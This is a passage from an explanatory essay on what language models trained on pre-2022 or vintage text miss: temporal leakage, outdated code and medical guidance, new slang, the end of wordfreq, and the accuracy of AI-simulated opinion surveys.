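GPT-2 XL came within a point of talkie on HellaSwag with about an eighth of the parameters. The models differ in size and in the amount of text they were trained on, so the table is a weaker test of the effect of the text's age than the comparison with the twin. The wording of the questions also affects scores. When Luo and colleagues had a language model rewrite 2,048 HellaSwag questions in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent.

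These models are not well informed even about their own period. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about 1,744 of the events, and counted an answer as right only if it had the correct year and added information that was not in the question. The chat version of talkie gave right answers for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM for 6.2 percent. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the chat version of talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge when it answered freely, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini is a far stronger model in general, and it has also learned from what people later wrote about the past.

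Much of what anyone can know about a period comes from later writing about it. For *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on 12,262 classical Chinese books selected as older than 1840, then tested it on official annals from the 1910s and 1920s that narrate the years from 1645 to 1911. Relative to a modern model, its surprise was lowest for the events of the 1770s and rose almost continuously from there, so the rise began decades before the intended cutoff. The court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's until 1856. When Liu added the later records to a smaller model's training text, the excess surprise after 1840 fell from 33 to 16 percent.

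A corpus that closes in November 2022 must have the same weakness, with thin coverage of the events shortly before it closes. It contains the first nine months of news about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but hardly any of the histories, inquiries and corrected casualty figures that followed.

### Learning to program from 1930

The digital computer was invented after talkie's cutoff, so its corpus contains nothing about programming. Levine and colleagues tested a series of vintage models and their modern counterparts on HumanEval, a standard set of Python programming problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model got 100 attempts at every problem. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. They solved only problems that needed a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or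 a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Further training can teach a model much more than a few examples in a prompt. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of software repair, each showing step by step how an agent worked on a fault in a program. The fine-tuned model solved an average of 4.48 percent of 446 real repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. A companion model, first trained on web text and then given the same fine-tuning, solved 5.75 percent. It was presumably built from the matching web-text model that the talkie team offers for controlled comparisons in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

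The difference is about six tasks out of 446, hardly more than the variation between runs. Both scores are low, so the comparison cannot show what would happen with stronger models. Still, a model pretrained without any text about computers came close to one pretrained on the web once both had seen enough examples of the work. This is encouraging for anyone with a 2022 corpus, which already contains Python, because learning a new library is a far smaller step than learning to program. But the examples did not come from old text. They probably did not come from people either, since the same developer had an AI model generate 400,000 such examples for an earlier project, *mini-coder*.

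### When later text gets in

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an early version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his laws. Roosevelt took office in 1933, more than two years after the cutoff. The 13-billion-parameter version also produced some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This is temporal leakage, which occurred because text from after the cutoff had entered the training set. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus for anachronistic phrases, but a modern document with a wrong date, or a recent editor's introduction to an old book, can pass such a filter.

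Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their model to the library catalogue, which can date a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began. A volume of *Mineral resources of the United States*, which started in 1882, brought the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 into a corpus that was supposed to end in 1913. The *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which started in 1789, brought in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Liu's first attempt at a Chinese corpus also misdated books. It dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, so it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. After a thorough repair, Liu still found at least four books that were too late for the corpus, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

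The same catalogue fault would let machine-written text into a pre-LLM corpus, since a journal founded in 1989 may have published issues in 2025. AI transcription of scanned books is also a risk. Levine and colleagues found that it inserted modern facts into old pages.

Few of the leaks show up in the models' answers. In Luo and colleagues' test, no model was fully right about more than 0.1 percent of the events after its cutoff. This is less reassuring than it appears, because a model can have seen a leaked document and still fail to repeat what was in it. TypewriterLM could recall only 6 percent of the events it was supposed to have learned about.

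### Software and medicine since 2022

Programmers often change a library's functions and publish new versions several times a year. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, used to have its own histogram function. Its makers have removed it and direct users to a function in another library, so code that used it correctly in 2022 now stops with an error. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of eight Python libraries in which models used deprecated functions, which a library's makers advise against using, at a rate of 25 to 38 percent. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) summarises the same test and gives the recency of the training data as the main cause. This explanation fits the large rise in loss on PyTorch documentation that Li's group measured.

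Medical advice can be reversed. In 2024 the European Association of Urology recommended that doctors consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some cancers of the urinary tract. It removed the recommendation in 2025 because the drug had lost its American approval for that use. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the case to show how a model with outdated knowledge could delay a better treatment. A corpus frozen in 2022 would contain the favourable early results but not the withdrawal.

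However, committees often write down what specialists have been doing for years, so not all new guidance contains new knowledge. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that models sometimes follow recommendations published after the models were released. It gives the example of advice on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery, which appeared in a 2025 guideline but was already in a 2019 consensus paper. The harm from old text is therefore concentrated in the recommendations that reversed earlier practice, and the model cannot identify them.

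### Text about chatbots

A pre-LLM corpus contains almost nothing about today's chatbots. It includes science fiction about thinking machines, research papers on GPT-3 and decades of writing about simpler chatbots, but lacks accounts of what people use the new ones for, how they fail and how to phrase requests to them. It also lacks most reports of AI systems misbehaving in real use. The missing reports could be an advantage if models tend to imitate the behaviour their training text attributes to systems like them, but a disadvantage if models need such reports to recognise a mistake.

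A developer can still make a chatbot from old text. ChatGPT necessarily learned from text older than its release. But someone has to supply examples of how an assistant should respond, and modern material can enter at this point, as it did in the talkie project. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's responses during further training, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After the grading stage, an earlier version of talkie wrote in "listicles", the numbered lists common on the modern web.

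To keep a modern chatbot's prose out of TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer into the training examples only if all its words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". The version trained on 287,860 of these examples followed instructions about as well as talkie on three of four measures. A model can therefore learn to converse without learning a modern chatbot's prose, although Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples and other models helped to select the rest.

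### Giving the model documents to read

The quickest way to add knowledge of later events is retrieval, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The developer collects current documents, cuts them into passages and builds a searchable index. When a user asks a question, software searches the index for the passages that best match the question and places them in the prompt. The model then predicts an answer from the question and the passages. A chatbot's web search works the same way, with the live web as the collection.

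For a single fact about a later event, one good document may be enough. Skills and corrections are harder, because the model has to apply the passage and sometimes follow it over what it learned in training. Ashik and colleagues tested this with 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. The 11 models they tested all had earlier training cutoffs or, in one family's case, an earlier release date. Given a short note describing the change, the models wrote programs that made some use of it in 75 percent of attempts, and 43 percent of those programs ran. With the full documentation, 93 percent of attempts used the change, and 66 percent of those programs ran. Over all attempts, the share of programs that both used the change and ran rose from about a third to about six in ten.

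Even with the documentation, only 58 percent of the programs that used a changed version of an existing function ran, a lower share than for new functions or replacements of old ones. Ashik and colleagues think that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most with what the model has already learned. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own work raised the overall share of running programs by about 11 percentage points. Most of these models were small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the best models of late 2026 would surely do better.

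Models given later knowledge would probably not apply it perfectly, judging by the best evidence from medicine. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines and gave 14 models the old recommendation along with evidence from the new guideline. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0 percent of the revisions but fully applied only 77.9 percent. A typical failure was to omit a criterion for which patients should receive a treatment. Not every omission is dangerous, and Sol's advice was clinically correct in 91.6 percent of cases. Two clinicians examined 300 answers from a much smaller model and judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong.

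Zeng and colleagues also explicitly told the smaller model to prioritize the new evidence. The share of answers that retained outdated content fell from 5.9 to 4.3 percent, but the share that applied the revision in full barely changed. Most of the failures therefore do not seem to come from the persistence of old training text. The prompt itself contained the old recommendation, and some of the models may have learned the new guideline in training. A model trained on a frozen corpus would have the same difficulty applying a revision, without any training on the new advice to help it.

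Retrieval can also fail at the search step, before the model reads any document. In a case from *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a coding assistant with internet search had to compute a mathematical function in a particular version of PyTorch. The correct function call depends on whether that version is old enough to need a different library, and the assistant got it wrong. A search also needs a query that points to the missing fact. A model with no information about a drug's withdrawal has little to prompt a search for it unless the developer makes the model check every recommendation.

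### Training the old model on new text

Continued pretraining updates a finished model's weights by resuming next-token prediction on text from after its cutoff. Developers usually adjust the weights in smaller steps than in the original run, because large steps would damage what the model has already learned. Even with small steps, a model trained only on new text gradually gets worse at predicting old text, which researchers call forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old text in with the new.

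Li and colleagues, whose measurements of ageing appear in the previous section, built their collection of monthly web crawls mainly to test this procedure. They pretrained a model with 3 billion parameters on the crawl of May 2013, then updated it on each of the 113 later crawls in turn. In one version, every update used only new text. In another, half of each update came from the new month and half from all the earlier months in equal parts. The table gives the extra loss in nats (lower is better) compared with a model trained from scratch on all the months.

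| Text used for the test | New text only | Half new, half old |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from earlier months | 0.082 | 0.007 |
| Web pages from the current month | −0.011 | 0.007 |
| Current PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Current NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| Current answers on a mathematics forum | 0.030 | −0.008 |

Replaying old text improved results on the older library and on mathematics but worsened them on PyTorch, partly because many of the replayed pages were older than PyTorch. The best overall method combined replay with step sizes that shrank over the years. On general web pages, it did about as well as training a new model from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. On the 22 general tasks, it scored 1.3 points lower than the model trained on everything at once.

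These results show that a frozen corpus could usefully supply the old half of the mixture for as long as anyone keeps it, but the new half has to come from elsewhere. The latest of Li and colleagues' crawls must contain a good deal of machine-written text, which they did not separate out, so the experiment does not show whether an update works equally well on human writing alone.

### Where the new text would come from

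Retrieval, continued pretraining and fine-tuning on new examples all need text from after the frozen date. A developer who froze the corpus because later text is contaminated must therefore find clean later text or accept some contamination. The risk is smaller with retrieval, which needs only a modest number of documents that a developer can choose by publisher. A urology guideline, for example, is trustworthy because the association that issued it is answerable for it, even if a committee member drafted a paragraph with a chatbot. Retrieval also leaves the weights unchanged, so a machine-written document in the index can cause a wrong answer to one question but cannot start model collapse. Continued pretraining needs far more text than anyone could check document by document, and any flaws in that text go into the weights.

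Human authorship is also a poor test of whether some new knowledge is worth adding. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, and in some cases the system wrote the first version of the proof. A frozen corpus excludes these proofs because of their date. A rule that admits only new human data would also exclude the originals, even though a proof-checking program can verify every step of a formal proof regardless of who or what wrote it. A developer who follows the rule has to wait for a mathematician to write an account of the result, then establish that the mathematician did not use a model to write it.

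## New words and changed meanings

A corpus frozen in 2022 also misses later changes in vocabulary. People have since coined words, given old words new meanings, and started to use some words much more or less often. These changes affect an old model in different ways, and the ones that increase its prediction errors least can do the most harm.

### Rizz, slop and delve

"Rizz", slang for charm, comes from the middle of "charisma" and became widely known in 2023, so a pre-LLM corpus can contain only a few early examples. A model can still process the word because its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, accepts any string of letters. The tokenizer has a fixed list of pieces that were common in an earlier sample of text, and it splits any word not on the list into shorter pieces that are. It might split "rizz" into "r" and "izz", neither of which has anything to do with charm.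 According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), models internally rebuild a split word from its pieces. A model that was never trained on "rizz" has presumably not learned the whole word, so it must infer the meaning from the pieces and the rest of the sentence.

Models guess a new word's meaning better when its parts are themselves words. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, asked models to define recent Korean words. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly defined 62 percent of official and institutional terms from before its cutoff when their parts revealed the meaning, and 8 percent when they did not. Familiar parts can also mislead. Some models got the Korean version of "TACO trade" wrong because "taco" was already a word. In this stock-market phrase from 2025, "TACO" stands for "Trump Always Chickens Out".

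In 2022, "slop" meant watery food, pig feed or, loosely, rubbish. It now also means worthless content that AI systems produce in bulk. The tokenizer still treats the word the same way, so nothing about it indicates a new meaning. A model trained only on older text would interpret calling a website slop as criticism, but not as a complaint about machine writing. If a user asked it to remove the slop from a reading list, it would probably look for bad prose.

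"Delve" has kept its meaning, but it became much more common after ChatGPT's release. If its frequency rose from one word in a million to ten, then, ignoring context, an old model would give it a tenth of the probability it should. The model's loss on each "delve" would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, too high. Because the word would still be so rare, this would add less than 0.00003 nats to the average loss. The model's error is in the word's frequency, not its meaning. The harm comes from many small shifts together, such as the steady drift in subjects and parts of speech that Thomas and colleagues measured in web text.

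How well a language model predicts a new word is a poor guide to how well it understands the word. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) compared three types of new English vocabulary: words for new concepts, such as "long covid"; words built from existing parts, such as "doomscrolling"; and old words with new senses, such as "ice" for petrol cars parked in charging bays. The tokenizer of Meta's Llama models split the words for new concepts into the shortest pieces, averaging 2.36 characters, compared with 3.24 for the old words with new senses. Models also predicted the words for new concepts least well, yet they defined and translated them best, perhaps because many were widely discussed before the models' cutoffs. The old words with new senses were the easiest to predict but had the lowest shares of correct definitions and translations. Excess loss, the usual measure of how far a model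 has aged, will therefore tend to miss changes of meaning.

### The end of wordfreq

The database wordfreq, which Robyn Speer maintained as a free Python library, records how often people use words but is no longer updated. ConceptNet's *wordfreq* explains that language software often needs to give more weight to rare words. In a product review, for example, "defective" is far more informative than "use". By the time of ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.5*, the library could rank nearly 400,000 English words. It combined many sources because counts from Wikipedia alone misrepresent how people write outside encyclopedias. According to 404 Media, the other sources included film subtitles, news, books, websites, Twitter and Reddit, and the library covered more than 40 languages. 404 Media also reports that academics used it to study slang and changes in language.

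wordfreq's data stops in about 2021, and by 19 September 2024 Speer had announced that it would not be updated again (jmason.ie, 2024). One reason Speer gave, in a note on the project's page, is that generative AI "has polluted the data" (quoted in Tesio, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*). wordfreq took some of its counts from the open web, which Speer describes as full of machine-written slop that skews them. Speer's example is "delve", whose overall frequency ChatGPT had reportedly raised about tenfold. Speer doubts that anyone has "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans".

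The other reasons wordfreq ended have little to do with contamination. X, formerly Twitter, no longer offers its raw feed, and Reddit has replaced its free public archives with expensive ones. Speer also no longer wanted to do this kind of work, because generative AI had taken over the field and people now suspected anyone who collected text in bulk of plagiarism. Speer refused to build anything that might benefit the companies responsible. Wordfreq might well have ended even if a perfect filter for machine writing had existed in 2024.

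The library's old figures still show how common "defective" was in 2021. They are also now useful for measuring change, since nobody could show that "delve" had become ten times more common without a count from before the rise. But they don't show how people write now. The frequency for "slop", for example, predates the meaning that Speer's own note relies on. In the project's description, Speer writes that the world with a reasonable way to collect reliable frequencies "is not the world we live in now".

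Machine-written text interferes more with measuring how often people use a word than with discovering that the word exists. A frequency is a share of all the words in a sample, so machine-written text anywhere in the sample distorts it, whereas a few dated examples from people are enough to show that a word exists. Kim and colleagues gathered 4,271 recent Korean words, 237 of which first appeared in 2025 or 2026. They searched newspapers, chat messages, video comments and other sources, and had language models judge the candidates. A person checked 200 of the accepted words and agreed that 95.5 percent were new. A developer could keep a list of new words up to date this way, but the list would not replace wordfreq's frequency estimates.

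### Tests on new vocabulary

In the earliest of the large tests, from 2024, Zheng and colleagues had five systems, including GPT-4 and Google Translate, translate 100 English sentences into Chinese, each containing a new word. The systems got 34 to 47 percent of the sentences right. When the researchers replaced the new word with a common one that also fitted, the figure rose to 67 to 73 percent. Words missing from the training text do not account for the whole gap, since the systems also did worse on words that had emerged before 2020. In a related exercise, a typical error was to define "angel shot", a code that tells a bartender a customer feels unsafe, as a cocktail of whiskey and cream.

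Those systems are now old, and the test did not separate words that could have been in each system's training text from words that could not. Kim and colleagues made that separation in October 2026 for 21 models, using words first recorded in 2020 or later. Given only the word, the 13 commercial models correctly defined an average of 34.7 percent of the words from before their cutoffs and 11.1 percent of the later ones. The eight open models, six of which have fewer than 10 billion parameters, averaged 11.1 and 1.1 percent. A model can sometimes work out the meaning of a word that was not in its training text, so the commercial models' score on later words does not necessarily mean that the text included them.

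Models are worse at defining recent words, even those recorded well before the training cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training text ends in February 2026, defined 71 percent of the words that lexicographers had recorded for 2020 but only 41 percent of those for 2024. Across five models, the share for words from the cutoff year was between 13 and 30 percent. New words take time to accumulate examples, and the models did better on words with more examples in the researchers' own collection. A model trained on a corpus that closes in November 2022 will therefore learn little about many of the words coined in 2021 and 2022, even though the corpus contains them.

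Two other recent tests show that new vocabulary is hard even for models that could have seen it. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,785 words that first appeared in Korean news between 2020 and 2024. Models defined the newer words less well, and all nine models had trouble identifying the source words of blends and abbreviations, such as *danmato*, from the Korean for "sweet" and "tomato". The best model, GPT-5.4, scored just under 50 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong source words. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese expressions, and the best, Kimi-K2.5, correctly defined 67.7 percent of them. Many of these expressions are years old, so the test measures knowledge of internet slang more than the effect of a training cutoff.

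The Chinese test also includes existing expressions that have gained new meanings. For example, the word for fish farming now also describes keeping several romantic prospects at once. GPT-5.1 correctly defined 55 percent of these expressions, but when it had to choose which of four sentences used a word in its new sense, it was right 96 percent of the time. The other three sentences all used the ordinary sense, so a model could pick the odd one out without being able to define the new sense.

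### Putting a definition in the prompt

Someone who favours a frozen corpus can reply that none of this requires new pretraining, since a model can learn a word from a definition in the prompt. *NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions that depend on the meaning of terms the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries added in 2022 and 2023. One question was whether a sentence about a "tall relative", an influential patron, is plausible; ChatGPT took the phrase to mean a relative of great height. On the 2022 terms, 15 models averaged 57.7 percent accuracy without the definition and 87.1 percent with it. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 66.6 to 98.9 percent.

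The result supports the reply, but less strongly than the figures suggest. Deng and colleagues chose the terms whose meanings were hardest to guess from the spelling, so a definition helped more than it would for an average new word. GPT-4 also wrote the questions and discarded those it could not answer when shown the definition, which partly explains its near-perfect score. But other models that had no part in this did almost as well. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached 96 percent.

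Examples of a new word in use help a model less than a definition does. In the Korean test, Kim and colleagues gave three models either one sentence containing the word or web search, which can find an existing explanation. The table shows how often each model correctly defined words from after its cutoff.

| Model | Words | Word alone | With one example | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 23% | 42% | 70% |
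| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 46 | 15% | 17% | 52% |

The samples are small, and the scoring was strict. Around a fifth of the answers with web search were partly right but received no credit. Even with search, all three models failed on nine of the 46 words that were too new for all of them.

Models define new words better when they are given more examples. *NeoN* (2025) tested a model with a cutoff of December 2023 on 81 Polish words from 2024, and the model's definitions were best with five examples, the most it received. Zhao and colleagues tested three leading models on 1,058 Chinese expressions that all three had failed to define. The models correctly defined 37 to 50 percent of them with one example sentence, and 53 to 67 percent with three. A language model had written these sentences using the correct definitions, so they may reveal more of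 the meaning than the sentences a user would come across.

Defining a word in the prompt works least well for old words with new meanings, because the model has already learned another meaning. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), an instruction that "letter" means "mouse" raised the probability of the newly correct ending to a sentence from 0 to 59 percent and lowered that of the ordinary ending from 18 to 2 percent. The other 39 percent or so went to other endings. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports that after a prompt redefined "doctor" as "forest", models still gave extra probability to words that suit a real doctor, such as "hospital". Both experiments use arbitrary redefinitions, which are probably harder to follow than a natural extension such as the new sense of "slop".

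The Korean results show the same pattern. When Kim and colleagues asked the commercial models how speakers had formed a word, providing a definition raised accuracy by 10.8 points for words from after the cutoff but only 3.3 points for words from before it. This is partly good news for people using a model trained on a frozen corpus, because explaining a word that barely appears in its training data, such as "rizz", will work better than correcting the meaning it learned for a familiar word.

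A model may also know what a new word means and still handle it badly. GPT-4 passed all of Zheng and colleagues' knowledge tests for 64 of their 100 new words, but it produced good translations of only 34 of the 64 sentences containing those words. Models are also less likely to write new words than older substitutes. The researchers removed new words from passages, then ranked 5,002 possible replacements for each by how well a model predicted the resulting text. On average, the original word ranked 463rd and an older substitute ranked 45th. An old model given a glossary could therefore understand current slang but still write with the vocabulary of 2022.

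The glossary itself would be cheap to write. The three dictionaries added 2,900 terms between April 2023 and March 2024. At thirty words each, the definitions would be about the length of a novel, which a developer could pay people to write every year. However, dictionaries are slow to add slang. Even Urban Dictionary, which accepts entries from the public, contained only 44 percent of the words in Zheng and colleagues' collection. Software that looks up unfamiliar words as they arise, a form of retrieval, would catch "rizz" but not "slop", because "slop" is a familiar word with a new meaning.

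A glossary can't correct a model's outdated word frequencies. An entry for "delve" wouldn't help, because the model's training data already covers the word's meaning. Current frequencies would have to come from a large sample of what people write now. wordfreq used to supply such figures, but Speer stopped updating it because that sample was no longer available.

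## What people think now

Measuring opinion, like measuring word frequency, requires a current sample of people. In June 2026, 52 percent of American adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). That figure describes what adults felt at the time, whether or not they are right to worry and whatever opinion a developer has trained a chatbot to give as its own. A model that declines to take sides on abortion can still report that 60 percent of Americans want it to be legal in all or most cases.

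Facts about what people think now are less definite than the date of an election. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, points out that the percentage of voters who would choose a candidate today is much less real than a count of ballots. People's answers also change. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that when people answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, their second answer fell on the other side of the scale's midpoint 8.1 percent of the time. The total for a large sample is steadier because switches in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

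### Why an archive records opinion badly

Pew selects its survey panel at random from the whole adult population, counts each member once, and adjusts for groups that are over- or under-represented. That is why 3,488 answers were enough to estimate the 2026 figure to within 1.8 percentage points, the margin stated in Pew Research Center (2026).

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) describes training corpora as convenience samples. They contain whatever was easy to collect, and nobody chose the writers to represent the public. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, points out that only some people write in public and that they choose what to say there. Crawlers then miss conversations, private messages and most of what people post behind a login. Someone who has posted a thousand comments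 about immigration counts a thousand times as much as someone who has posted one, and people with no opinion on the subject hardly appear.

A pre-LLM corpus is therefore a poor record of what people thought, even in 2022. Web pages from 2026 are unrepresentative in the same way, so adding them makes the corpus more recent but not more representative.

### What has changed since 2021

The record then becomes outdated in three ways: people change their minds, younger adults replace older ones, and new questions arise. Replacement is the slowest. Suppose 2 percent of adults die each year, the same number of people turn 18, and these new adults are 30 percentage points more likely to hold some view than those who died. The share of all adults who hold it then rises by only 0.6 points a year.

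Attitudes to AI have changed much faster. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), shows the percentage of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI. Each party includes the independents who lean towards it.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
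| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

A frozen corpus can reflect the first two columns at best. The total then rose by 14 points between one survey and the next. That is far too fast for generational replacement to explain, so most of the rise must come from people who changed their minds or thought about the matter for the first time. The wording of the question stayed the same, but the AI that people had in mind surely changed. By February 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots and roughly one in four used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

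The total has hardly moved since 2023, but the parties have changed places. A model given only the 2023 figures would be right about the country in 2026 but ten points off for each party, too high for one and too low for the other. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 39 percent in 2024 and 55 percent in 2026, according to Pew data reported in Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). These figures can't show how much of the rise came from people changing their minds, because anyone aged 18 to 22 in 2026 was too young for the 2021 survey.

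Approval of President Trump also changed quickly, falling from 47 percent in February 2025 to 34 percent in April 2026. Most of the later decline was among Republicans.

Many other answers barely change. The Baltimore Area Survey, which covers the city and the county around it, asked 44 questions in both 2025 and 2026. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) ranked these questions by average answer in each year and found a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. On six questions about difficulty in getting around, the average answer moved by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results cover one year of change in one metropolitan area, and many of the questions concern everyday life rather than morals or politics.

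### Asking a model to answer for the public

These changes would matter less if models could infer current opinion from older text. Researchers test this by having a model answer a questionnaire in the role of particular people, then comparing its answers with those from a real survey.

Early results were encouraging. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, 2024) had ChatGPT rate 11 social and political groups and found average scores close to those in American surveys from 2016 to 2020, though the simulated people's answers varied too little. But those surveys predate ChatGPT, which may have learned from reports of their results. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) may have the same problem, because three of its four models had training cutoffs after the survey results came out in February 2024, although the researchers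 tested for memorised figures. Few studies test models on new material. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with people's on unfamiliar scenarios.

Pew Research Center ran the largest recent test on current questions and published the main results in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). It created a "digital twin" of each of several thousand panel members. According to its *Methodology* (2026), Pew gave Claude Opus 4.6 the person's age, religion, county, past votes and other characteristics, 71 further items from a 2025 survey on political attitudes, and a short commentary on the person that GPT-5.1 had written in the role of a social scientist. Opus then answered one question at a time, with its earlier answers in its context.

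Across nearly 300 questions from three surveys between January and April 2026, the simulated percentages were wrong by an average of 12 points. On about 28 percent of the questions, the average error was above 15 points. The table shows a few results, some from Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026).

| Percentage of American adults who | Real survey | Simulated |
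|---|---|---|
| approve of Trump's performance (April) | 34 | 46 |
| approve of the military strikes against Iran | 36 | 48 |
| accept immigration officers covering their faces | 38 | 17 |
| have heard a lot about data centers | 25 | 3 |
| want abortion legal in all or most cases | 60 | 62 |
| can name a right the First Amendment guarantees | 52 | 98 |

Even in the good result on abortion, the simulation underestimated the groups at both extremes. The simulated share who wanted abortion to be legal in all cases was 13 percent, compared with 23 percent in reality, and the share who wanted it to be illegal in all cases was zero percent, compared with 11 percent.

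Bafna and colleagues ruled out memorised results by publishing their predictions before the survey took place. They simulated 1,271 Baltimore residents who had taken part in 2025 by giving GPT-4.1 each person's characteristics and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey, though ten had appeared in 2024. It predicted fairly well which questions would get high or low average answers, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But on 20 of the 22 questions, the spread of answers differed from the real one by more than chance would explain. For example, 85 percent of the simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16 percent of real ones.

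### Whether age causes the errors

Outdated knowledge seems to explain some of the simulation's error on Trump's approval, but not all of it. The simulation gave 46 percent in both January and April 2026, almost exactly the real figure from February 2025. But it put approval among Republicans at 88 percent, 19 points above the real April figure of 69 percent. Republican approval had never gone above 84 percent in Pew's surveys during the second term, so outdated knowledge could account for at most 15 of those 19 points.

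Over the whole test, the age of the text seems to explain even less. Pew had asked more than 120 of the questions before, and the average error on these was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed. Age cannot explain the First Amendment result, since the amendment's guarantees are not new. Opus presumably relied on its own knowledge, although its instructions said that people can realistically be wrong about facts. Similarly, GPT-4.1 predicted that 4 percent of Baltimore residents would know nothing about the neighbourhood of Homeland, but the true figure was 56 percent. Models also rarely answer that they have no opinion. Where a question offered "not sure", people chose it 16 percent of the time and the twins 4 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026). Training on text that undecided people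 seldom write would probably produce a gap like this, but training a model to be helpful could have the same effect.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tried to isolate the effect of later training. They compared three base models, which have been through pretraining only, with versions of the same models that their developers had trained further as assistants. Each model answered 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey as if in an interview, and another model sorted its replies into the survey's options. The measure of error was the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for the simulated and real results to match:

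TVD = ½ × (sum over the options of |simulated share − real share|)

The base models' average error was between 25 and 27 percent and the assistants' between 37 and 46 percent. The assistants also roughly doubled the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, whereas the base models shrank them to about 70 percent of their true size. Later training therefore probably causes much of the exaggerated partisanship in Pew's results too, but nobody outside Anthropic can check this because the base version of Opus is not public.

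Later training does not fully explain the error either. A guess that every option is equally popular had an error of 27 percent, and the base models did hardly better on this measure. They did clearly better than the guess on a second measure, which penalises an answer less if it is close to the right one. The rest of their error may come from unrepresentative text, from mistakes in sorting the replies, or from a mismatch in time, since the models' text runs years past the 2019 survey. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave the effect of time an open question. Unrepresentative text is a plausible cause, but no one has yet measured its effect separately.

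Two models of similar age can also give very different answers. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), 69 percent of real adults were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. Opus gave 70 percent and GPT-5.1 gave 100 percent. The date of the training text is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

These figures overstate the problem for someone who asks a chatbot what the public thinks, because models do better when they estimate the percentages directly instead of simulating one person at a time. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for direct estimates of the 2019 survey results, its error was only 14 percent, although those results had been public for years. Pew's researchers knew that direct estimates tend to be more accurate, but chose twins to see where a simulation goes wrong.

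### Slow opinions and new questions

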